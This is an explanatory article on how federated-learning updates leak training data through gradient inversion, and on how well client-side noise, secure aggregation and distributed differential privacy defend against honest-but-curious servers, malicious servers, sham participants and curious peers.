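# Client-side defences against gradient leakage in federated learning, and the limits of trusting the server

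## How federated training works and how an update reveals training data

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. A central server sends the current model to the participants. Each participant uses its own records to work out how the model should change and sends that change, called an update, back to the server. The server combines the updates, sends out the improved model, and the process repeats. The name comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google. Their 2016 paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, focused on phones, whose owners' photos and typing were useful for training but too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre. Hospitals and banks have since taken an interest for much the same reason.

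An update is a list of numbers as long as the model itself. Researchers have shown that they can recover a photograph or a patient's record from such a list, which most people had for years assumed was impossible. The technique is called gradient inversion, and its result is called gradient leakage. The server is best placed to do this because it receives every update. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that participants still have to trust the server to some degree. Client-side defences reduce how much trust is needed. A participant can alter the update before sending it, for instance by adding noise or leaving out most entries, or it can check the model it has received. Whether such a defence works depends on what the update contains to begin with.

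### One round of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answer for a given record is from the right answer. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter. If a parameter's slope is positive, raising the parameter increases the loss, so training lowers the parameter. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters.

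In the simplest federated version, FedSGD (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the standard name for this kind of training), the server picks some participants and sends them the current parameters w. Participant k computes gₖ, the average gradient over its nₖ records, and returns it. The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to participants with more records, and takes one step:

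w′ = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ / n) · gₖ

Here n is the total number of records that the round's participants hold, and the learning rate η sets the step size. The next round starts from w′.

Exchanging messages after every step is slow, especially over phone connections. McMahan and colleagues instead proposed FedAvg, an algorithm that lets each participant take many steps between messages. The participant splits its records into small batches, takes one step per batch, and runs through its data several times. It then sends its updated parameters to the server, which averages them with those from other participants. A participant with nₖ records, batches of size B and E passes over the data takes E · nₖ / B steps per round. For example, 600 records, batches of 50 and 20 passes give 240 steps. In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than training that synchronised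 after every step.

Under FedSGD, the server has an exact gradient, computed at a model it knows. If the participant sends new parameters instead of the gradient, the server can still recover gₖ after a single step by subtracting them from the old parameters and dividing by η. Under FedAvg, the server knows the participant's starting and final models, but none of the models in between.

### Cross-silo and cross-device training

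*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings that share little beyond the training round. In cross-device training, the participants are up to ten billion phones or other small devices. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, and each device will probably take part only once. Google's Gboard keyboard works this way. In cross-silo training, the participants are organisations, typically between 2 and 100. The server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round.

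*Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) gives two examples of the second kind. Owkin, a medical AI company, worked with pharmaceutical firms to train drug-discovery models on their confidential screening data. In finance, the Chinese online bank WeBank and the reinsurer Swiss Re analysed data jointly to offer financial and insurance services.

Privacy is harder to protect when a federation has few participants. A server that runs a federation of five hospitals receives an update from each one every round and knows which hospital sent it, and an average over five updates hides much less than an average over five thousand. A phone mostly holds data about its owner, whereas a hospital holds records about thousands of patients, who take no part in the training and cannot check it. Accuracy also matters more for hospitals. As Huang and colleagues point out, a keyboard that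 suggests the wrong next word does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, so a defence that lowers accuracy by a few points may be tolerable on phones and unacceptable in a clinic.

Researchers who study leakage consider two kinds of server. An honest-but-curious server follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn what it can from the updates it receives. An active server, often called "malicious", departs from the procedure, for example by altering the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, note that the active server extracts more, but participants who inspect the model may detect the attack. The honest-but-curious server is weaker but can still reconstruct records.

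### Division in a fully connected layer

McMahan and colleagues argued that updates should be fairly safe because an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but the second depends on how much data there is. One of their networks for recognising handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, and each digit image has 784 pixels, so a gradient computed on one image has over two thousand entries per pixel. Even an update computed on 600 images has more entries than the images have pixels in total. This does not prove that an attacker can solve for the pixels, but in one common type of layer solving for them takes a single division.

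In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. One output unit, or neuron, computes

a = W · x + b

where x is the layer's input, W the row of weights that belongs to this neuron, and b its bias, a single added number. The weights and the bias influence the loss L only by way of a. Raise b by a tiny amount and a rises by the same amount, so the slope of the loss with respect to b equals its slope with respect to a. Raise the third weight by a tiny amount and a rises by that amount times the third input, so the slope for that weight is the same number again, multiplied by the third input. For the whole row:

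∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂a

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂a) · x = (∂L/∂b) · x

For a single training example passing through a fully connected layer, each row of the weight gradient is the corresponding entry of the bias gradient times the layer's input x. The update contains both gradients, so the server can recover x by dividing a row by its bias entry, provided that entry is not zero.

Suppose the input is (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and the bias gradient of some neuron is −0.4. The participant sends that bias gradient and the neuron's weight gradients, (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20). Dividing each weight gradient by −0.4 recovers the input exactly, regardless of the label or the number of later layers.

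The division requires only that the bias gradient is not zero. With the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values of a with zero, the gradient is zero when a is negative because the neuron then has no effect on the answer. But a layer has hundreds of neurons, and the server needs only one that was active. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) credits the observation to work by Phong and colleagues in 2017 and to Jonas Geiping and colleagues, who proved in *Inverting Gradients* (2020) that the division works wherever the layer is in the network. The division recovers the input to that layer. In a network built entirely of fully connected layers, the first layer's input is the record itself. Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, so the division recovers an intermediate description of the image, and the attacker still has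 to reconstruct the pixels from it.

An even cruder leak occurs when a model represents a text only as a list of the words in it. The non-zero entries of the gradient then reveal exactly which words the user typed, as McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote.

### What a batch does to the division

Participants rarely compute a gradient on one record. Add a second record to the example, (0.6, 0.4, 0.1), for which the same neuron has a bias gradient of −0.1. On its own it would produce the row (−0.06, −0.04, −0.01). The update contains only the totals: a row of (−0.14, −0.36, −0.21) and a bias gradient of −0.5. Division now returns (0.28, 0.72, 0.42), which is neither record. It is a mixture, four-fifths of the first and one-fifth of the second, because −0.4 is four-fifths of −0.5. (Averaging over the batch instead of adding up would halve both totals and leave the result as it is.)

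Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, prove that for a batch of any size, division returns a combination of the inputs whose weights add up to one. Some weights can be negative. If the second bias gradient had been +0.1, the weights would have been 4/3 and −1/3, and the result would have been about (0.07, 0.93, 0.63), which is on the straight line through the two records but not between them.

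When an update comes from a batch, dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a weighted mixture of the records, and the weights differ from neuron to neuron. With two records, all the mixtures lie on the line that passes through both, so the server can find that line from any two different mixtures. For a picture with thousands of pixels, this greatly narrows down what the records could be. If a neuron responds to only one record in the batch, the division returns that record unmixed. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) applies the division to mini-batches at the fully connected layer of a convolutional classifier, treating the bias gradient of a class as the contribution of a single record.

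### Inversion by optimisation

Most networks are not so obliging that one division settles the matter, and the attack that made the problem widely known takes another route. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, start from a guess. The attacker fills a dummy image and a dummy label with random numbers, runs them through the model, whose parameters the server knows, and computes the gradient they would have produced. That gradient will be nothing like the real one. The attacker measures the squared distance between the two and changes the dummy image and label in whatever direction makes it smaller, again and again:

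minimise ‖∇W(x′, y′) − ∇W‖² over x′ and y′

where ∇W is the gradient that the participant sent and ∇W(x′, y′) the one that the dummy data give. It is ordinary training turned around, with the parameters held still and the data adjusted. As the gradients come together, so do the images.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on images of digits, house numbers, small colour photographs and faces, and obtained near-copies with a few stray pixels after up to 1,200 iterations. With the language model BERT, they recovered sentences from a conference web page nearly word for word after about thirty iterations. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the networks had random, untrained parameters and the image network used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU to provide the second derivatives the method needs.

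How close is a near-copy? The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

M is the largest value a pixel can take, and MSE is the mean squared error, the average over all pixels of the squared difference between reconstruction and original. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.01 gives 20 dB, and every further tenfold reduction adds 10 dB, so a higher PSNR means a worse leak. Zhu and colleagues reported errors below 0.03 (above about 15 dB) on all four datasets, against more than 0.2 (below about 7 dB) for an earlier method. PSNR can mislead when judging defences because it compares images pixel by pixel, so a reconstruction shifted slightly to one side can score badly even though the face in it is easy to recognise.

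Larger batches slow the attack down. The gradient of a batch does not depend on the order of its N records, so there are N! equally good solutions, and the search moves back and forth between them. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by adjusting one dummy record at a time, but larger batches still needed more iterations.

Later attacks regained much of the lost effectiveness by using general knowledge about images. Almost all possible grids of pixel values look like static, and an attacker can rule those out in advance. The 2020 attack of Geiping and colleagues adds a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels and compares only the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths. Other groups used stronger assumptions of this kind, known as priors. Some use the running averages that certain networks store about their training data, and some use an image generator trained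 on similar pictures. Bouros and Liavas object that many models contain no such averages, and that an attacker may not have a dataset close enough to the private one to train a generator. That objection has some force for a federation of hospitals with an unusual type of scan, but little for ordinary photographs or English prose.

### The subspace attacks of 2026

Two attacks from 2026 combine the guessing used in 2019 with the algebra of the fully connected layer. One of them, TIGER, by Kalikman and colleagues, works on text. A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of d numbers and multiplies these vectors by several weight matrices. As before, each column of such a matrix's gradient is a combination of the vectors of the tokens in the batch. If the batch has T tokens and T is smaller than d, these columns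 span only a T-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space, much as two arrows in a room define a single flat plane. The vectors of the true tokens lie in this subspace, while the vector of a wrong token almost certainly lies outside it.

DAGER, an attack from 2024, goes through the vocabulary and keeps the tokens that pass this test. The test has to be strict, so a little noise or rounding makes it fail. TIGER replaces the yes-or-no decision with a distance that it reduces step by step. It starts from random vectors and measures how far they, and the outputs of the first fifteen layers for them, lie from the corresponding slices. It looks up the nearest real tokens only at the end. Kalikman and colleagues tested TIGER on 16-token passages with Gemma 3, an open language model from Google with four billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of single tokens that the original and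 the reconstruction share (the ROUGE-1 score) when the participant adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient.

| Passages in the batch | No noise | σ = 0.00001 | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Batch size makes a large difference to safety only when noise is added. Without noise, a batch of eight is hardly safer than a single passage. DAGER scored between 86 and 94 on gradients without noise and zero at every noise level in the table. Merely storing the gradient in a 16-bit format also reduced DAGER's score to zero, but it lowered TIGER's by less than five points.

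Kalikman and colleagues chose these noise levels because the model's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly changed until σ passed 0.01. They did not run the attack between 0.001 and 0.01, where the noise would still have had little effect on accuracy and presumably given better protection. The attack's test rules nothing out once the batch contains as many tokens as the vectors have entries, because the slice then fills the whole space. The attacker must also know how many passages there are and how long each one is. TIGER is more fragile on an encoder, a type of model in which every token influences every other. There it recovered 90.8 per cent of tokens from a single passage without noise and 48.1 per cent at the smallest noise level.

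TIGER does not need inside knowledge of the participant's texts. It draws its starting vectors from statistics of Wikipedia articles, and the scores stayed practically the same when Kalikman and colleagues used film reviews instead.

Bouros and Liavas do something similar for images. They carry out the division for every neuron and fit the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent on which the resulting mixtures lie. They then run gradient matching with a penalty for candidate images that stray from it. They measure the results with LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person, so lower values mean closer copies. On a three-layer network with batches of 64 small photographs, one version of the attack scored 0.206, compared with 0.482 for the 2020 method. With batches of 256, the two scored about the same (0.587 and 0.597, respectively).

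The attack's success also depends on the network, as results on the other dataset show. With 128 pictures per batch, the same attack scored an excellent 0.092 on a network with one activation function and a poor 0.664 on a network with ReLU. The ReLU network had ten or fewer active neurons in its middle layer, which gave the attack too few mixtures to fit anything. Keeping the batch size secret doesn't help much. An attacker who guesses too low does worse, but one who guesses too high often does better. With 16 real pictures and a guess of 32, the score improved from 0.161 to 0.034. The extra places absorb duplicates, and the scoring counts only the best 16 reconstructions, assuming that a person can tell a photograph from rubbish. All these scores are averages over five batches.

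### Many local steps

These results concern a single gradient, as in FedSGD. A FedAvg update is the sum of many gradients, each computed at a slightly different model and usually on a different batch, and the server does not receive the intermediate models. If the server treats the sum as one gradient at the starting model and searches for images that match it, no set of images, including the true one, would match exactly.

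*NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much protection a participant gains by training for several steps before sending an update. An attacker could simulate the whole training run for every guess at the images, but the computation grows with each step. An earlier shortcut computes the gradient of the guessed images at one point on the straight line between the starting and final models, and adjusts that point along with the images. *NL-SME* lets the point leave the line, with a penalty, and averages the gradients at two models on either side of the point. The participant in the experiment held 50 small colour photographs and trained on them in batches of 10.

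| Attack | PSNR after 100 local steps | PSNR after 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 method, matching at the starting model | 14.9 dB | 12.0 dB |
| One point on the line | 21.5 dB | 18.2 dB |
| Two points around a movable centre | 26.1 dB | 23.9 dB |

A typical pixel is off by about 6 per cent of the full brightness range at 23.9 dB and by about 25 per cent at 12 dB. Local steps therefore weaken the older attack, but testing FedAvg against that attack alone would overstate how well it protects. Going from 100 steps to 250 lowers the newest attack's reconstruction quality by about two decibels. A few local steps may even help the attacker, since the newest attack did best at 25 steps and got worse as steps were added.

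Xia and colleagues also test their attack under conditions that favour the attacker. They assume that the server knows all the labels and the settings of the local training, and their models start from random parameters. Their largest dataset had 200 images, and reconstruction quality fell as the number of images rose. A hospital that trains on 50,000 scans is very different from this, and how much such attacks matter in practice is disputed. But a small clinic, or a large one that computes its updates on small batches, is closer to the conditions they tested.

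### Differential privacy

A poor reconstruction score applies only to the attack that produced it. DAGER scored zero and TIGER scored 71 per cent against the same model under the same amount of noise, so a participant that relied on DAGER's score would have badly underestimated its exposure. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that covers every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Whatever a participant sends, it would have been almost as likely to send the same thing if any one record had been missing from its data, so an observer can learn very little about that record.

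Formally, let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into an output, for instance into everything that a hospital sends during training. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any output, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, which should be far below one divided by the number of records. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. If δ is ignored, an observer who starts out 50 per cent sure that a certain patient is in the data can become at most about 73 per cent sure from what the hospital sends at ε = 1, but could become practically certain at ε = 8. Saying that a system is differentially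 private therefore means little without giving the value of ε.

The protection also depends on what counts as one record. For phones, the sensible unit is often everything on the device. For a hospital, it is the patient. If ten scans of the same patient are each protected at ε = 1, together they are protected only at ε = 10.

Adding noise to an update does not by itself make it differentially private. Bouros and Liavas used the standard method, scaling each record's gradient down to a fixed maximum length and adding noise, and could still make out some pictures from a batch of 32 when the noise was as strong as the gradient. In a larger network, they could do so when the noise had about thirty times the power of the gradient. They acknowledge that this much noise may give only a weak formal guarantee. An update without noise gives no formal guarantee because it is a fixed function of the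 data, so removing one record can make a previously certain output impossible, which no finite ε allows.

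## Why trusting the central server is not enough

Differential privacy depends on added noise, and in many federated systems the server adds it. The server collects the exact updates, averages them and adds noise to the average before sending out the new model. Outsiders who study the model then learn little about any one patient, but the server has already seen every update without noise. Tran, Pham and Wong (2023) conclude in *Personalized Privacy-Preserving Framework for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* that this arrangement gives participants virtually no protection from a dishonest server. Such a server could also leave the noise out.

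The case against relying on the server's good conduct has three premises:

1. The server reads the updates, writes the model and often chooses who takes part.
2. Participants can verify very little of this.
3. Even a well-meaning operator can lose control of its server to thieves, to its own staff or to a court order.

A privacy guarantee has to hold whatever the server does, so the server's promise to behave well does not qualify as one. How far clients can rely on assumptions about the server's behaviour depends on the federation.

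### What the server controls

An honest-but-curious server can already reconstruct records from the updates it reads, using attacks such as TIGER and its predecessors. A server that also sets the model's weights can recover more. A neuron that responds to only one record in a batch exposes that record unmixed with others, but few neurons in an ordinary network do this. Tran and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 20 images recovered cleanly from a batch of 100, for an unaltered layer of 1,000 neurons. By setting the weights, the server can make each neuron respond to fewer records, which raises the share of images recovered cleanly.

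The choice of participants matters because an update is safest when it is combined with many others. When the clients are phones, the server can choose participants almost without limit, since no device knows the others. In a federation of five hospitals, the server has little choice once the members have signed up.

### What participants can check

A phone cannot reliably distinguish an altered model from an honestly trained one. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues give several reasons in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023). The phone has no information about the other participants' data, each training step uses a random sample of records, and different hardware produces slightly different results. The phone also receives the model only in the occasional round for which the server selects it. Its owner usually cannot inspect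 the training software, which often comes from the company that runs the server.

A hospital is better placed to check the server, because it sees every version of the model and may run its own software. But to confirm that the server averaged correctly, it would need either a cryptographic proof or the other hospitals' updates, which those hospitals want to keep private. Research on active servers generally assumes that participants do no checking. In *No More Guessing* (2026), for instance, participants load whatever parameters the server sends and start training.

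Inspecting the model also doesn't show clients what happens to their updates afterwards. *GUIDE* (2025) notes that participants cannot detect an honest-but-curious server, because it follows the procedure exactly. Such a server can keep copies of the updates and wait for better attacks. Noise that stopped DAGER in 2024 did not stop TIGER two years later. Clients therefore have to trust the server, and whoever takes it over, for as long as the records remain sensitive.

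### Breaches, insiders and court orders

*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) lists some well-known cases in which companies failed to protect the data they held. Thieves obtained personal information about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Chinese hackers broke into Google's servers in 2009 and targeted source code and the email accounts of activists. American phone companies sold their customers' locations to data brokers, who sold them on to bounty hunters. None of these cases involved federated learning, and someone who steals updates still has to invert them, so a breach of a federated server should usually do less harm than a breach of a database. This is a reason to prefer federated learning to pooling the data, but it does not make the updates safe.

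A small group of employees could make a company's server misbehave for a few training rounds without management knowing. Boenisch and colleagues point to research on large software companies, where two or three employees were generally enough to approve a code change.

Courts and security agencies can order an operator to hand over what it stores, and a contract with the participants does not override that order. An operator that deletes every update after use has less to hand over or lose, but participants must also trust that it deletes them.

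### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that stops the server from reading individual updates. It reveals only their sum, which is all the server needs for training. Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the best-known version in 2017.

Suppose silos A, B and C hold the numbers 3, 5 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One silo adds the mask to its number, and the other subtracts it from its own. The masks are 10 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 6 for B and C.

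| Silo | Own number | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +10, +20 | 33 |
| B | 5 | −10, +6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | −20, −6 | −22 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server adds 33, 1 and −22 and gets 12. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and only the true total remains. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, which makes a masked number look completely random.

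An update has millions of entries, and agreeing on millions of masks would be slow. Each pair i and j therefore agrees on one short secret sᵢⱼ and feeds it to a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches it into as many numbers as the update has. Participant i, whose update is vᵢ, sends

yᵢ = vᵢ + Σ_(j>i) G(sᵢⱼ) − Σ_(j<i) G(sᵢⱼ)

Full protocols also handle participants that go offline halfway through, whose masks would otherwise stay in the sum.

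Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, distinguish two benefits that participants expect from secure aggregation. The sum obscures individual contributions, and if something leaks from it anyway, nobody can tell whose data it was. How well the sum obscures contributions depends on the size of the federation. In FedSGD, the sum over five hospitals with equal batches amounts to the gradient of a single batch five times as large. *Dealing Doubt*, a survey of inversion attacks by Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024), found that aggregation and larger batches could generally defeat an honest-but-curious server. That was a fair summary in 2024 and is still reasonable for large batches of images, but TIGER has made it outdated for short texts.

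Secure aggregation is designed to let the server learn only the sum of the silos' updates and whatever can be deduced from it. In a small federation, that can be a great deal. If three silos hold 3, 4 and 5, anyone who knows the sum and two of the values can calculate the third, however strong the cryptography. With only two silos, each can find the other's value by subtracting its own from the sum. *VFEFL* (2025), a scheme for aggregating encrypted models, therefore requires at least two honest participants.

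### Distributed noise

Secure aggregation adds no noise, so it does not provide differential privacy by itself. Distributed noise adds that protection with little loss of accuracy. Each participant adds a small amount of noise to its update before masking it, and once the protocol sums the updates, the combined noise is enough to protect everyone.

When independent random numbers add up, their variances add up too. If the sum of ten updates should contain noise with standard deviation σ, each participant adds noise with variance σ²/10. Ten shares give a variance of σ² and hence the intended standard deviation. If only one of the ten participants adds its share, the standard deviation is σ/√10, about 32 per cent of what the others' promises implied. (Boenisch and colleagues divide by one less than the number of participants, which makes it 33 per cent.)

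| Participants | Noise left if only one adds its share |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

The privacy parameter ε grows roughly in inverse proportion to the noise, or faster. A participant that counted on ε = 1 would instead have an ε of about 3 or more in a group of ten, and about 30 or more in a group of a thousand. By this measure, a hospital in a small federation has less to lose from its partners' dishonesty than a phone in a large one.

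Each participant could instead add the full amount of noise itself. It would then be safe whatever the others did, but the sum of ten updates would contain √10 times as much noise as necessary, and the model would be less accurate. Boenisch and colleagues see a conflict of interest here. The server's operator wants an accurate model, so it has a reason to ask for small shares of noise, which protect a participant only if the other participants are honest.

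### Sham participants

Boenisch and colleagues later showed that a server can get around secure aggregation and distributed noise together by filling a round with sham participants that it controls, known as Sybils. Their server can register new participants, choose who takes part and alter the model. It abuses these powers in only a few rounds and trains honestly in the rest, which makes the attack hard to notice and still produces a good model. The Sybils are a small fraction of all registered participants.

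These assumptions are strong but plausible. Google staff had already added 189 fake devices to the training of the Gboard keyboard for a research project.

In an attacked round, the target is the only genuine participant. In the three-silo example, the server supplies the 5 and the 4 itself, so it learns the 3. The result contains only the small share of noise that the target added. The server has also altered the model so that the target's update contains more records that are not mixed with others.

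Boenisch and colleagues tested this with small colour photographs, in rounds of 50 participants with 20 images each. They varied how many of the 50 were honest and counted how many of the target's images the server could separate from all others.

| Honest participants, including the target | Target's images that the server could separate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
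| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

Even without controlling the whole round, the server could separate a quarter of the images when 20 participants were honest and 30 were shams. The typical reconstruction was mostly noise, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 0.015 in the most favourable case for the server. The altered model partly makes up for this because the same image appears in the gradients of up to 70 out of 1,000 neurons, each time with different noise. Averaging 70 copies reduces the noise about eightfold, and several of the averaged images were recognisable. The attack also recovered much of the text of film reviews. It did worse on reviews that the model already classified correctly, because their gradients were close to zero.

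Even the intended noise was weak in most of the image tests. Its total was a tenth of the clipping bound, the length to which participants scale down any longer gradient. By the standard formula, this gives an ε above 90 for a single round (with δ = 0.00001), which is hardly a guarantee even when everyone is honest. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the attack would work against a federation with adequate total noise. Whatever the intended total, though, the target gets only a fraction of the protection it expected when shares of the noise are missing.

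Boenisch and colleagues trace the problem to an imbalance of power. The server admits the participants, picks them for each round and writes the model, while the participants cannot verify the model or one another. Forcing every participant to compute a correct gradient and add the correct noise would not help, because the server knows exactly what its fake participants have sent, including the noise, and can subtract it. Participants would have to establish that the others are real, independent parties.

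They conclude that people should join only if they trust the server or if they protect themselves locally, for example by adding enough noise to be safe without anyone else's help. They acknowledge that local noise makes the model worse, which makes operators less likely to adopt it. Both options also assume that participants control their own software, which phone owners seldom do, although a hospital with its own technical staff can insist on it.

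### Why the protocol cannot fix this by itself

Gilbert makes the argument general. Suppose that participants can reach each other only through the server and that no trusted third party vouches for anyone's identity. The server can then pretend to be all the other participants. A hospital believes that it is computing an average with four others, when in fact the server is playing all four parts. That leaves two parties, and the result is an average of the two:

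y = (x₁ + x₂) / 2

The server has the result y and its own input x₂, so it can compute the hospital's update as x₁ = 2y − x₂. No cryptographic protocol can prevent this, because the server is meant to receive y.

The proof is sound, but it holds only if participants have no independent way to recognise each other. Secure aggregation normally relies on a public-key infrastructure, a register that links each participant to a cryptographic key. Gilbert objects that the server could bribe or impersonate whoever keeps the register. That objection is hard to answer for millions of phones, but five hospitals could avoid the problem by exchanging keys at a meeting.

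### Different models for different participants

Pasquini and colleagues found a way to bypass secure aggregation even when every participant is genuine and has a verified key. The protocol protects the updates that go into the sum, but each update depends on the model the participant received. The server controls that model, so it can send one version to the target and another to everyone else.

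A server can choose model parameters that keep every ReLU neuron inactive, whatever the data. The gradient is then zero, and a participant who trains the model returns an update of zeros. If the server sends this model to participants B and C but sends the normal one to A, the updates from A, B and C become 3, 0 and 0, and their sum is exactly A's update. The same attack works with a million participants. Secure aggregation still works as designed but does not protect A's update, which is why Pasquini and colleagues speak of a "false sense of security".

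B and C can easily notice this version because their gradients are zero, but A, the victim, sees nothing unusual. A subtler version suppresses only a tiny part of the update. In one experiment this was two parameters, or about 0.0007 per cent of the network. The server prepares the target's model so that these two parameters receive a gradient only if a particular record is in the batch. The server must already have that record, so the attack reveals only whether the target used it. That is still sensitive if, for example, the record is a patient's scan and the target is a cancer clinic. Across three image datasets, the test was right about 99 per cent of the time for batches of up to 128, and at least 96 per cent of the time in the worst configuration. All the errors were false alarms, usually caused by similar-looking images.

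Distributed noise protects better against this attack than against sham participants. Boenisch and colleagues point out that B and C are honest and still add their shares of noise, even to an update of zeros, so the total noise can be sufficient. Pasquini and colleagues reply that participants nevertheless lose their anonymity, because everything in the sum now comes from one known participant.

One proposed defence against a server that sends participants different models is for each participant to derive its masks from the model it received as well as from the shared secret. The masks then cancel only when everyone has the same model, so a server that sends out different models gets random numbers. This defence needs trustworthy keys, and it does not protect against a server that sends the same altered model to everyone.

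Later protocols close some of these gaps. In *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the server learns an entry of the sum only if a minimum number of honest participants contributed to it, so the server gains nothing by suppressing everyone except its target. But the newer protocols also depend on some party being honest. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) constrains a dishonest server with signatures and proofs, but assumes that the initial registration of participants and keys was honest. *PRoVeFL* (2026) divides the work among two or more servers and requires at least one of them to be honest. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) uses trusted hardware because a server that freely selects corrupted participants can undermine distributed noise.

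### Attacks by other participants

Even an honest server would not remove the risk, because participants can also learn about each other's data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack by a participant that follows the procedure and only analyses what it receives.

Every participant sees the model before and after a round. The difference, divided by the learning rate, is the average gradient G of all c participants. The attacker knows its own gradient g and can remove it:

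R = (c · G − g) / (c − 1)

R is the average gradient of the other silos. In a federation of two, it is the other silo's exact gradient. Secure aggregation does not prevent the attack, because the attack uses only the average that every silo receives.

With more participants, R mixes many texts. Earlier attacks, including TIGER, fail once the batch contains as many tokens as the model's vectors have entries. Shrikanth and colleagues get past this limit by working in repeated passes. In each pass, they use the gradient to propose likely sentences, calculate the gradient each one would have produced, and keep those that match. They then subtract the confirmed sentences' contributions from R, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

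In the main test, four other participants each held 32 film-review sentences, and the attack targeted a small language model with 160 million parameters. It recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. The first pass found 51, and seven further passes found the other 49. The best result on batches beyond the old limit was 80.2 per cent, while three earlier attacks recovered no complete sentences. Emails and medical abstracts also leaked, as did data from participants who trained for several local steps.

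Recovery fell as more sentences were averaged together, to a little over 40 per cent with 512 sentences, and it approached zero for much larger batches. The paper claims 100 per cent precision, but in a test on longer emails, with 96 tokens per text, only two-thirds of the sentences that the attack reported were real. The full method also works only on models that run two parts of each layer in parallel, such as Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version for the more common sequential design is less precise.

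Clipping the gradients did not affect Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, since clipping only rescales them. Adding noise stopped the attack completely at every level tested. This offers only limited reassurance, because they did not adapt their attack to the noise, and TIGER succeeded where DAGER had failed.

An honest server can protect participants from curious peers by adding noise to the average before it sends out the new model, but this does not protect them from the server itself. Noise that a participant adds to its own update helps protect against both.

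### How much of this applies to hospitals and banks

Many of these attacks were developed for federations of phones, and the members of a silo federation have good reasons to think they are less exposed. They know each other's identities and sign contracts, so a member that cheats risks a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. To surround one hospital with fake members, the server's operator would have to invent several hospitals, forge their paperwork, and persuade the real members to admit them.

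Many researchers doubt that active servers are the main problem. Kalikman and colleagues and *GUIDE* both describe the honest-but-curious server as the more realistic case. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) treats it as the primary concern in real deployments. The paper argues that participants can detect the traces left by altered models, so active attacks are a separate problem with separate remedies. Shi and colleagues disagree and call malicious servers a realistic threat that violates privacy far more severely.

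For a small consortium, the replies considerably weaken the attack with sham participants, but they work less well against real members who collude. The smaller the federation, the fewer members need to collude. In a federation of three where one member runs the server, that member needs only one accomplice to learn the third member's update, even under secure aggregation.

Careful admission is still worthwhile, because sham participants are hard to recognise by their behaviour once they have joined. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) studied shams that sabotage a model trained by hospitals rather than steal data. One defence gave no weight to participants whose updates were suspiciously alike. It worked until each sham added its own random noise, which left the honest hospitals' updates more alike than the shams'. The defence then discounted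 the hospitals' updates instead, and by the 26th round five shams had all the weight in the average.

Assuming that the server is honest but curious is a reason to worry less about altered models, but it does not justify sending unprotected updates, since TIGER and the other passive attacks need only those updates. A contract is also weakest against this kind of server, because reading an update leaves no trace and nobody can sue over a breach they never discover. Nor does a contract bind anyone who steals the updates.

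### What regulators expect

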